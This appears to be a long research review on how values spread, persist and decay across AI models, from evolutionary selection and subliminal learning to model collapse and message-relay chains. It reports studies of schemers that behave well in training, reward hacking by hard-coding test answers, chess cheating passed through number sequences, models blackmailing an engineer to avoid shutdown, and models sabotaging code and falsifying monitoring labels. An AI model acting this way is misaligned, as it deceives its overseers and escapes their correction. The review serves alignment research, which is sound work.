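The Price equation separates selection from transformation, and gradient descent belongs mainly to the transformation term. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes learning algorithms and natural selection with a single law, but processes that satisfy the same equation can still work differently. The difference matters in practice for values, because selection by itself can only make existing dispositions more or less common, whereas gradient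 descent can give a model a disposition that no earlier model had.

Selection happens when people choose between models. Engineers may train several versions and keep one, a company may build its next model from the one that sold best, and users may switch from one model to another. Suppose four models score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for candour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and customers prefer flattery. Engineers build each successor by training a copy of an older model, which raises the copy's score by 0.2.

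| Model's candour | Successors | Candour of each successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | none |

The four models have an average candour score of 0.5. If each model is counted once for every successor it has, the average is 0.35, so selection changes the mean by −0.15. Training then adds 0.2, which brings the successors' average to 0.55, a net change of +0.05. Someone who saw only the averages before and after might conclude that customers reward candour. If the engineers had added 0.1 instead, the average would have fallen to 0.45, even though they would still have been training every model to be more candid.

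### Is training like evolution?

Many writers compare training with evolution, even though gradient descent doesn't select among copies. Some use the comparison to argue that AI might improve suddenly. Natural selection slowly produced human brains, which learn much faster than genes change, and human abilities then advanced greatly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Gradient descent might likewise produce a learning process inside a model that works faster than gradient descent itself. The model's abilities would then increase suddenly, which people who worry about AI call a "sharp left turn".

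Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. An animal learns throughout its life, in perhaps billions of small steps, but what it has learned dies with it, and selection only slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. In Pope's explanation, humans advanced rapidly when culture allowed them to keep what earlier generations had learned. Training doesn't have this problem, because gradient descent stores what a model learns in weights that engineers can keep.

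Pope overstates how much other animals lose, since young saddlebacks, for example, learn songs from their neighbours. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more generally that even if we can fully explain one episode in human history, it doesn't follow that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution, and that few historical comparisons would meet such a strict standard. This is fair, but it only leaves evolution as loose evidence, and gives no reason to expect training to repeat this particular leap.

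The analogy is stronger for values than for speed. Evolution left people with an appetite for sugar and fat that helped their ancestors survive but now makes many people ill. Training could similarly leave a model pursuing whatever went along with high scores, such as users' approval, in situations where the two no longer go together. This could happen under any process that rewards results, with or without copies or generations. The main difference is that engineers choose the training text, can test the model and can retrain it if they dislike the outcome. How much this helps depends on whether they notice the problem.

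### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AI systems that act against human interests. He argues that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will differ in their goals and abilities. Each generation will resemble the last, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train from scratch. People will also copy or imitate some agents more than others. He notes that copying needn't be exact, since the Price equation requires only some similarity between one generation and the next.

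He then relies on two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies that fear their rivals will cut back on safety and oversight.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

From these he infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. The selfishness of genes is different, because a selfish gene can produce an unselfish animal, such as a bee that dies for its relatives.

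Hendrycks gives several examples of how such traits could spread. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes earn more for its owner. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He adds that AI developers have already given up some safety for performance. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue followed rules that its designers could inspect, whereas nobody fully understands how today's much more capable systems reach their answers. This supports the claim that developers accept less control to compete, but it isn't evidence that the systems have become more selfish.

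Boudry and Friederich think the argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including a breeder choosing which dogs may have puppies, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. Humans have so far decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

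A clever agent might realise what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, because an agent with a reason to hide selfishness must already be selfish. They are right about the first selfish agent, but training could make some agents slightly selfish by accident. If tests then caught the obvious cases and missed the subtle ones, selection would favour subtle selfishness even if no agent planned anything.

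Markets also fall somewhere between breeding and blind selection. Darwin wrote of "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Customers who each pick the more flattering of two chatbots can likewise make chatbots in general less candid without intending it. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have unintended results, but they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy and conclude that even ruthless competition need not produce the dispositions that blind selection does. The comparison works best for failures that everyone can see, such as plane crashes, whereas users may never find out that a chatbot has misled them.

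Both sides agree that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves in competition with one another, or "went feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, selection would be blind and very dangerous. In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that humans should keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

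In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that this danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against it. This is a good reason to guard against self-copying systems now, but it does not show how likely such systems are.

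### Selection inside a single model

Hendrycks considers competition between AI systems. In 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which applies similar reasoning to the training of a single system. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates it. A *cognitive pattern* is anything in an AI model's computation that can drive its behaviour, such as a wish to please the user. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring actions. To predict which patterns will drive the model's behaviour after release, one should therefore ask which would contribute most to their own selection through the actions they cause during training.

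Three kinds of pattern do equally well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want a high score, or continued influence over the model, for its own sake. *Schemers* have some other long-term goal and behave well in training because keeping their influence will help them pursue it later. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives that happened to raise the score, such as drives to make a program pass its tests and to tell users what they want to hear.

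Suppose a model has to write a program, and the easiest way to pass the tests is to write the expected answers into the code. All three kinds of pattern will do this, so an engineer who catches the model cheating can't tell which is responsible. Footbinding posed a similar problem, because what families did rarely revealed why they did it. After release, a schemer might disable human oversight when it gets the chance, but a kludge probably wouldn't, because nothing like that ever raised its score.

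So even if we knew exactly what training rewards, we would still be uncertain about an AI's values. The model also shows that whether training counts as selection depends on what we treat as the population. If the population consists of whole AIs, gradient descent changes one member of it. If it consists of patterns competing to control a single AI, some gain influence and others lose it, which looks much more like selection. But patterns don't leave separate copies as genes do, so they aren't clearly replicators.

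*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model has large gaps. It leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them, which could be the main influence. It also leaves out cultural processes, which explain much of what humans want and may come to matter more for AI as systems gain longer memories and communicate more with one another.

### When a harmful belief passes the test

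Breeders can select only for what they can detect. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection with an imperfect test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on a safety test and another for its real value to the world. Models that do better on the test leave more copies. Real value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test.

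In the simplest version, if a belief's real value is unrelated to its effect on the test result, about a quarter of beliefs at the start do harm but improve the result. By the end, their share averages about 35 per cent. If the test tracks real value perfectly, no beliefs do both. Selecting more strongly for high scores mostly speeds up the process and hardly changes the final share, so releasing only the top scorers doesn't make up for a poor test.

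Another version draws beliefs from three clusters. One does good and tests well, one is nearly neutral, and one tests well but does harm. When 10 per cent of beliefs came from the harmful cluster, harmful beliefs that tested well ended at about 32 per cent of the total. The 32 per cent includes beliefs from the other two clusters that happened to do harm and test well, so the 10 per cent is not its starting point. Before any selection, about 26 per cent of beliefs would already be harmful and test well, if beliefs scatter around the centre of each cluster with a standard deviation of 1 and the other two clusters are equally common.

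Eicher also tried some remedies. Updating the test to target common harmful beliefs slightly lowered the models' real value when done alone. Making the test a better guide to real value reduced the share of harmful beliefs that tested well by about 4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining these two changes with random mutation of beliefs worked best. That share fell by about 9 points and real value rose, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher didn't test the three changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

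The simulation contains no language models. It assumes that beliefs act independently, their effects add up, every model holds the same number of beliefs, and all testers are alike. Even severe harm never reduces a model's chances, whereas a real company would probably withdraw a model that caused a disaster. Models inherit beliefs by copying, and some versions of the simulation also replace beliefs at random. Eicher compares these replacements to further training, but engineers train a model in a chosen direction. The simulation therefore omits most of the transformation that added 0.2 to each successor's candour in the earlier example, and its percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

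### Does selection inevitably follow?

Speaking about memes at a forum in Seoul in September 2026, Dawkins said that "Whenever a self-replicating entity exists, Darwinian selection inevitably follows", as Thu Vân reported. He thought that the internet and AI algorithms gave memes an ideal environment to mutate and spread in. He also compared the rise of AI to the origin of complex cells and of language, and suggested that AI might carry on human culture after humans are extinct. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Cognition spaces* that memes, which once depended on human minds and institutions, can now also multiply in language models.

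Taken literally, the remark leaves out variation, which Dawkins's own theory requires. If a company makes a million identical copies of a model and loses half, the remaining copies are the same as the lost ones. If people make exact copies of two different models and copy one more often, selection does occur, but once the other is gone, there is no variation left to select from.

Hintze tested this with language models. An exact copy of a model's weights does not evolve. Hintze then studied tiny models, with up to about a million weights, that reproduce by imperfectly training a successor. Their offspring inherited some of the errors, and selection improved the population. The share of a model's offspring that were exact copies of it rose from 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent after 16 generations. Dawkins's claim therefore holds for these models only because they made errors in training their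 successors.

Selection can also remove the variation it needs. In another experiment, models passed on slightly altered weights. Most of the populations with the highest mutation rate died out, and in 12 of them, models that copied themselves perfectly took over because none of their offspring carried a fatal change. Hintze thinks evolution in such systems may limit itself for this reason, since a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. A value in a perfectly copied model could in principle last as long as the copying continued.

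When copying was imperfect, traits that selection did not act on slowly decayed. One line of models carried 100 simple facts that had no effect on their reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed, and the models could answer 84 of the 100 questions. A value that did not affect how often people copied a model would be at similar risk, unless engineers kept training the model to restore it.

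Hintze considers it infeasible at present to evolve a population of large models. In one test, Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B teach a successor. After about two days on a powerful processor, the successor had regained only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests, and better copies would take much longer. Companies therefore still make the successors to large models and decide what to copy and what to change.

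## Do values survive training and pass from one AI model to the next?

A new model that starts from random weights may still end up with values like its predecessor's. It learns from much of the same text, and engineers may train it on the old model's output or repeat the old model's post-training. Researchers have tested each of these routes by changing what models learn from and measuring how they behave.

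### Text about AI

Training text contains a lot about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model writing as an AI assistant might therefore behave the way these texts describe AIs behaving. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most of the text about AI from one model's training data. For two other models, they added synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

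The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. In one, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

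| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also helped on the textbook scenarios, which the added documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent could both come from small models with no strong tendency either way.

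All four models then had the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, pretraining affects a model's later values, but the model doesn't simply keep the values displayed in its pretraining text.

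OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Engineers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on as many about badly behaved ones, then trained both extensively on mathematics, coding and reasoning. In multiple-choice scenarios like those above, the first copy still did better than the second, though by less. In most of the chat tests, the two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. The two were also about equal in tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating. In this experiment, the way the documents portrayed AI influenced answers to questions that resembled the documents but had little consistent effect on anything else.

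### How 164 examples outweighed a charter

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how later training can undo the effect of what a model has read. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. Others read as much about clerks who hire the cheapest crew. Both groups then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew chosen under the charter was always also the cheapest.

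In tests on voyages where the two rules conflicted, the models showed opposite priorities despite identical job training. Those that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the others chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the first group followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. After the reverse change, the second group chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

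This is less surprising than it seems, because the other 8,028 examples in the job training fitted both rules and only the 164 favoured one over the other. A company would struggle to keep such examples out, though, because its training tasks include many cases where cutting corners earns a higher score.

The models that abandoned the charter could still recite it. They endorsed it about as often as before and said they preferred following rules to making a profit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well, produced a similar gap between what models said and what they did. A model that reasoned in writing before it answered sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Anyone who had only asked the models about their values would have concluded that the values had survived.

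### A preference passed on in numbers

Engineers often train one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on a teacher's trait even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same weights as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than it had before the training.

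Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on one training method. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to adjust a model. Engineers leave each large table of weights, *W*, as it is and add the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here *α* is a scaling factor, and *r*, the rank, is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the engineers train all 16 million of its weights in *full fine-tuning*, but only 64,000 numbers with a rank of 8.

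Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and in 50.4 per cent after training at rank 32. After training at other ranks, the figure was only 1 per cent at rank 2 and 22 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The opening instruction also affected the results. The students had trained with a standard one that called them Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the students named wolves only about 13 per cent of the time. Other students trained with an instruction that called them ChatGPT. The best of these named wolves in 98 per cent of answers when tested under that name, and in about 1 per cent when tested as Qwen. The preference seems to have become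 tied to the name used in training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in the comparison between ranks. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned one only 3 per cent. But a student fully fine-tuned on a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher named owls 86 per cent of the time. Adding new sequences worked much better than repeating a small set many times. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*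 (2026) also reports that fully fine-tuned students generated cats more often after learning from a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

LoRA is therefore not necessary, but these figures are probably higher than usual, because Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate at which the trait passed on most strongly. An engineer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts number sequences it hasn't seen. When the researchers did that, the preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed on at any rank, although those for cats and dolphins still did.

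The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports the effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Google's Gemma, and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. The Qwen student that learned from a teacher fond of Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of a neutral teacher. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The question about animals asked for a single animal, and after training about half of the Qwen students' answers no longer followed that instruction, so the training had affected more than their preferences.

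### How can numbers carry a preference?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Camila Blank and colleagues propose an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the numbers inside the teacher in roughly one direction as it computes each reply. The shift makes words about owls more likely and slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to write those digits by shifting its own numbers in the same direction, which makes it favour owls too. In a model with different weights, the same digits would not correspond to the same shift. Blank and colleagues don't claim this explains every case.

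An experiment by Feng and colleagues fits the explanation. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student, from Meta's model family, on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few per cent. Subliminal learning is thus more likely to pass traits between models that share an ancestor than between rival companies' models.

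Students of different teachers come to favour different animals, so the number sequences carry some of the information that makes student and teacher alike. In this they differ from Sperber's contagious laugh, which only sets off something the second person could already do. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a student can also learn something it could not do before. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no book or website could have covered. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's unrelated text then accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, against 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next words. Students that saw only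 the teacher's written words picked up the format of the answers but none of the skill.

The same researchers altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at a chess game it could not win honestly, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on its number sequences, again with the probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent of games, and students of teachers without the habit did so in at most 7.3 per cent. A company that checked this training data by reading it would have found numbers and nothing about cheating.

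### How far can later training move values?

Post-training can make a model behave less like the people whose writing it learned from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people across a large collection of psychology experiments. Before post-training, each new generation of models in one family resembled people more closely than the last. Post-training then moved the models away from human behaviour, and it moved newer generations further. The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and language, so it may have more to do with training models to give correct answers than with values.

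Training a model in one narrow habit can change how it behaves in general. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and it began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting a character, which suggests one possible explanation. A character who would secretly give a user unsafe code would probably do other harm too, so training that strengthens the habit strengthens the whole character. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect it from this effect.

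Good conduct can spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report that OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behaviour.

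Engineers can limit unwanted changes by penalising a model for moving far from its original state. Anna Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to train a model that misbehaved only in one narrow area. But Feng and colleagues found that penalties of this general kind strengthened subliminal learning, which is another way for a model to acquire unwanted traits. They suggest that acquiring a favourite animal is a simple change to a model, and that a student model pushed to keep changes simple will fit the teacher's numbers that way instead of memorising them.

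Values that later training never contradicts may last longer, but they can also fade. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the job training. One model that had read about the charter followed these clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not, so reading had some effect even without practice. In a second experiment, models read about an invented programming language and then practised only some of its rules. As they practised, they became less likely to follow the other rules, much as the unused facts in Hintze's evolving models slowly decayed.

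A model may also affect how much training changes its values, since some models have acted to preserve their values when they had evidence that training would change them.

### What do developers do to make values last?

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a constitution, a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. The constitution covers the company's mainline models for general use, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the constitution in training. Anthropic first trains models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, then on example conversations, and finally through reinforcement learning in a wide range of situations.

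One of the company's tests puts a model in a fictional office where it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training the model on enough of the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the researchers trained a model on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations like the tests. This cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user about the user's own dilemma worked at least as well, with far less text. Perhaps a model that has learned the reasons for an action can apply them to new cases, like the apprentice who understood that the carpenter was trying to get the nail in straight.

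Kutasov and colleagues report that these gains lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found that the effects of its documents mostly disappeared. The two results are compatible. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in detail, and the reinforcement learning in its experiment also rewarded harmless conduct. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers and deliberately included nothing about safety. Neither experiment shows whether a value would survive long training that rewarded the opposite. In Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), models read about their intended values before practising them. The reading reduced misbehaviour however many practice examples followed, from 1,250 to 80,000, though those examples taught the same values as the reading.

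Older models also help to pass the constitution on. Claude wrote the advice conversations and revised its replies to fit the constitution better. The revision reduced the resulting model's misbehaviour from about 19 per cent of tests to about 1 per cent. If Claude consistently misread part of the constitution, its revisions could teach the next model the same misreading, even though the text had not changed.

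The charter experiment showed that a model can keep its stated values without keeping the conduct that goes with them. In Anthropic's experiments, stated values and conduct were more closely linked, and models that had learned the constitution better also blackmailed less often. But the models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Part of what the model had learned was tied to a name, as with the students that showed a preference for wolves only when the test called them ChatGPT.

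Good conduct in one test also doesn't guarantee good conduct in others. After training on scenarios similar to a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

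We know even less from tests about how often a model lives up to its values in ordinary use. OpenAI came closest to measuring this with a test built from real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations, but it chose those most likely to lead a model to deceive the user. The test therefore shows how models behave in difficult conversations but can't show how often they deceive people overall. None of these studies follows one value through several generations of a model in everyday use, which is the kind of record that persistence studies try to reconstruct for people.

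### What disappears when models learn from models?

If each model learns mainly from text that the previous one wrote, the text gradually becomes less varied, a process known as *model collapse*. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared it with the transmission chains that psychologists run with people. They used two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next model learned from them. Each new model started as a fresh copy of the same base model, just as each person in a human chain starts with an ordinary human mind.

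Rare linguistic forms disappeared first. Verbs became more regular in English, German and Turkish, and constructions that depend on social context disappeared before purely grammatical ones. The relation between how rare a form was and how fast it disappeared closely matched the pattern in studies of people.

Part of the reason is how models choose their words. The researchers used a common setting, a *temperature* of 0.8, which raises the probability of each possible word to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With two alternatives, this is the formula for conformist transmission with an exponent of 1.25. The researchers also kept only enough of the most likely words to make up 95 per cent of the total probability. Suppose that a model learns exactly how often each of two words occurs in its training text, and that the rarer word starts with a 20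 per cent share. Its share falls to 15, 10 and 6 per cent over three generations, and to zero in the fourth. Real models learn less exactly, and they also bring tendencies from earlier training.

Those tendencies work like Sperber's attractors. The psychologists Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of idealised learners, each taught by the one before, ends up reflecting the learners' initial expectations, whatever the first one was taught. The fishing villages that drifted towards equal shares lost all trace of their original customs in the same way. A long chain of models would likewise reflect the base model more than the people who wrote the first text.

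Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. When each model passed all its passages to the next, this consistency rose to a score of 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The rise also occurred when the first text was artificial and completely regular, so it did not depend on removing irregularities from human text. The researchers think that learners favour patterns that are easy to learn, which makes the language more systematic for a while, but that it degenerates if it doesn't have to work for communication. The consistency lasted only when another model scored the passages, for example on whether a reader could answer questions from them, and the researchers kept the best 70 per cent. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not preserve it. In the Price equation's terms, selection for useful text offset the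 changes that learners kept making.

The experiment measured grammar and vocabulary, and values may not behave the same way. If they do, values that few people hold or that writers seldom express would disappear first, and common values that the base model already favoured would become more common. The chain also received no new human writing after the first generation. Companies can keep adding human writing to their training text, although earlier models will have written some of what they now collect from the web.

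## What happens to ideas and values that pass between AI systems and people?

Ideas can also pass between AI systems without any training. For example, one system summarises a report, another rewrites the summary, and a third uses the rewritten version to answer someone's question. Researchers study this by having models pass a message along a chain, as in the game Chinese whispers.

### A hundred relays

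For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's models, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only its message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

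Of the 26 facts and phrases tracked from the article, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the quotations, percentages and cautious phrases were lost within about three steps. The final texts were about 50 words long.

The text reached a short form that the model then passed on nearly unchanged, even though the instruction to give only the important parts encouraged cutting. If each step had removed even 5 per cent of what remained, almost nothing would have been left after 100 steps.

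Tone converged in a similar way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hesitant to absurdly certain. The texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended close to 4.4. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had already used Sperber's idea of a cultural attractor to describe this kind of convergence in chains of models.

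Not every chain settles into a stable version. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus received the fine. After a hundred, a small car received compensation because a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Round trips through French distorted the texts much less. Stricter instructions and less random word choice also reduced the distortion.

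### Arguments that share a text

Two of Ghafouri and Ferrara's other tests bear more directly on values. One used a text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.9 of the three views, and only 59 per cent still mentioned trade-offs. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some good paraphrases. The texts also increasingly presented the issue as a framework with numbered points instead of a disagreement between people, although they became only slightly more one-sided.

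The other test used arguments about whether to allow flats in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each debate had four arguments, a strong one and a weak one on each side, judged by earlier research on which arguments people think of and find persuasive. When all four appeared in the same text, 25 per cent of the strong arguments' content survived, compared with 14 per cent for the weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well.

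When arguments were passed on alone, their strength made little difference to how much of their content survived. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34 per cent of its content when passed on alone, but only 14 per cent alongside its rivals. A chain allows no selection between texts, but the arguments within a text do compete for space, much as Dawkins thought memes compete for attention. With competition, weak arguments lost an average of 15 percentage points and strong ones lost 3, but with only eight arguments in the study, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

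### What readers noticed

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original or a version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81 per cent of the factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed version answered 42 per cent correctly. The chain had removed some of the answers, so this gap has little to do with memory. The two groups supported the renovation about equally.

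However, people rated relayed texts about sweeteners as more credible than the originals. The rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 7 for a hesitant text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an overconfident one. The researchers had deliberately made the originals extreme, so a moderate version would probably have seemed more credible whoever wrote it. The losses in factual knowledge and the gains in credibility came from different texts, so the experiments don't show that people trusted a particular text more while learning less from it.

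The biggest change in some texts came at the last step, when the researchers told the model to write for a human reader. After 100 relays, 96 per cent of the texts that initially expressed anxiety still did. In the versions for humans, only 27 per cent did, and most of the others had become hopeful. A model's message to a person may therefore differ more from the original than its message to another model would.

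### People playing the same game

Chains of people are usually much shorter. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes an experiment with 1,080 people in chains of three, the standard length. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, people in such chains pass on negative information better than positive, social information better than other kinds, and details that fit stereotypes better than those that don't.

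Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave stories from earlier studies of people to an early version of ChatGPT. The model favoured the same kinds of content, as well as threats and things that defy ordinary biology, probably because such content is common in the text it learned from.

The newer results only partly match this. Anger and anxiety survived in over 90 per cent of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, but disgust survived in only 4 per cent. Most of the disgusted posts became hopeful, and most of the rest became anxious. But Eriksson and Coultas found that disgusting details help a story survive when people retell it. Their stories contained gruesome details, while the post expressed moral revulsion at an employer. Even so, a model that turns condemnation into optimism could weaken a value that people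 defend by being disgusted at those who break it.

### Conventions among copies of a model

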